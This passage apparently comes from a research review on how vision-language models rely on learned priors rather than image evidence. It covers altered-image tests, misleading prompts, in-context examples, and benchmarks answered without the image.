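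TDIUC has no shift between its training and test data for contamination to undo, but contamination can still inflate its scores, and probably does so unevenly across task types. The questions generated from COCO annotations have only 108 distinct answers, while positional reasoning has 1,300, so most positional answers must come from imported questions. Visual Genome is the largest source of imported questions, so a model trained on all of its questions may do well on TDIUC's positional questions partly because it has seen them before. Kafle and Kanan divided the photographs from outside COCO at random, so a developer who wants to avoid this has to remove TDIUC's own test photographs from the pretraining data.

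### Images that contradict expectation

Recent tests of priors mostly do not use a special training set. Instead, they change the image to contradict an expectation that a model is likely to have learned from almost any data, such as that strawberries are red.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares accuracy on original images with accuracy on altered versions in which the expected answer is wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. When nearly all the models tested got an altered image wrong, they usually gave the expected answer, which a general difficulty with edited images would not explain. Showing the original and altered images together helped many models, but only partly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, and their successors may perform differently.

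*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks two questions about each: what colour the object is in the picture, and what colour it usually is. It analyses only the cases where the model answers both correctly. In those cases the model has both the visual information and the prior, so the researchers can study how it selects between them.

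The prompt can also create a misleading expectation. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to locate an item in screenshots, with or without a sentence that named an outdated location. The sentence made 4.1% to 33.5% of initially correct answers wrong, depending on the model and how firmly the sentence was worded. Irrelevant text made 1.5% to 3.7% wrong. Of the answers that the misleading sentence made wrong, 69% to 99% changed to the location it named, so its content caused most of the errors.

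Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, looked inside models instead of editing images. They ran each question with and without its image and compared the model's internal state at every layer. In ten models and on six benchmarks, they found a layer *l\** after which the two states diverge much more for questions where the image changes the answer. Their measure of how much the image contributes is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, *L*:

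TVI = (1 / (*L* − *l\** + 1)) Σ*ₗ* *d*(*z*ₗ with image, *z*ₗ without image).

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on a visual reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.15 for the layers before *l\**. A large distance means that the image affected the model's internal state, but not necessarily that the model interpreted the image correctly.

### Missing ability and unused ability

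When a model answers that a three-legged peacock has two legs, it may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but default to the usual number for a peacock. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to separate these explanations by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". These examples do not change the model's weights, so a large improvement suggests that the model could already count the legs.

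The main test has 650 images that match expectations and 510 that contradict them. The tasks are counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces and describing where one object is relative to another. With 16 examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the contradicting images and 2.9 on the matching ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the contradicting images and lost 1.6 on the matching ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, scores should have risen about equally on both kinds of image.

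Models with around 30 billion parameters, from five families, improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points on the two kinds of image combined. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most, rising from 44.1% to 74.5%. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradicting images.

Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of different ways of answering:

P(answer) = Σ*ₛ* P(answer | *s*) · P(*s* | examples).

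For example, *s* could be recalling how many legs an animal usually has or counting the legs in the picture. Suppose a model counts on 20% of questions and recalls on the rest. Counting is right 90% of the time, while recall is always right on ordinary animals and always wrong on altered ones. The model then scores 18% on altered animals and 98% on ordinary ones. If the examples make it count on 70% of questions, the scores become 63% and 93%. This large gain and small loss resemble the counting results for Qwen3-VL 32B, which gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. If counting were right only 30% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy on altered animals only from 6% to 21%.

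Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed overall, which is evidence against a less favourable explanation. Half the examples in the prompt show unusual images where possible, so a model might learn to avoid the usual answer, as models can on VQA-CP. That should have sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence in a masking experiment, in which they blocked the parts of the image representation that identify the animal or object. Without any examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on tasks such as counting an animal's legs from 40.9% to 58.8%, and it worked better than blocking the same number of random parts.

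The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs. On pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no animal suggests an answer, the effect was inconsistent, and accuracy fell for some numbers. Many errors on images that contradict expectation therefore seem to occur because the model does not use an ability it has, but the models tested are still weak at counting larger numbers.

Other results from late 2026 fit this account to varying degrees. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) corrects models' bias towards certain answers, which raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 75.8% to 88.2% on 957 questions from GQA. Without the correction, Qwen models of similar size from three later generations scored 82.2%, 76.0% and 79.4%, so newer models were not steadily better at these questions.

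Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a gap in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. Sometimes a model chose a wrong word without the image and kept it after seeing the image. In these cases, Gemma 3 4B confirmed the relevant evidence, such as that someone was playing soccer, 92.9% of the time, but denied false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time.

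Fang and colleagues conclude that language can override the evidence even when models recognise it. A bias towards answering "yes" could also explain the results, because the right answer is "yes" on the questions that test for evidence and "no" on those that test for false statements. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the first set and zero on the second.

### Different questions about one image

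*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* keeps the images fixed and varies the questions, adding four new questions to each of 540 images from existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three of them using the original question or simpler questions about the image, and the fourth from the image alone.

All eleven models did worst on the fourth kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. According to the paper, such drops suggest that models rely on the wording of familiar questions.

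The drop of 40 points probably reflects the difficulty of the new questions more than reliance on priors. In the paper's own control, the six smaller open models answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly without the images. Guessing from the text can therefore account for only a small part of their accuracy on those questions, and losing it cannot explain so large a drop. The new questions are also harder. Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, against 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had supplied.

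VQA-Rephrasings, one of the datasets in FRAMES-VQA, tests the effect of wording more directly, because people rewrote each question without changing its meaning. The fine-tuned PaliGemma scored 78.90% on it, 7.4 points below its score on the VQA v2 validation set.

### Answering without the image

Any model can be tested without the image, even if its training data is unknown. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these questions, 2,190 (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one model.

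The 46% is little evidence that the models knew the answers, because at least one of five guesses is often right by chance. The set has 2,280 multiple-choice questions and 536 yes/no questions. If every multiple-choice question had four options and the models guessed independently, at least one guess would be right on 76% of the multiple-choice questions and 97% of the yes/no questions, or about 2,260 questions in total. This comparison is rough, because the real questions have between two and ten options, and models sometimes decline to answer or make the same guess.

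Comparing each model's accuracy with that of random guessing is more informative. *MMGist* asked models each question eight times without the image and found an average accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU. It attributes such results to clues in the question or options and to the models' general knowledge. Neither depends on a benchmark's training set, so a new split of the same questions would not remove them.

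A well-designed test can prevent most such guessing even by a recent model, as GPT-6-astra's four passes in 522 tasks without the media suggest.
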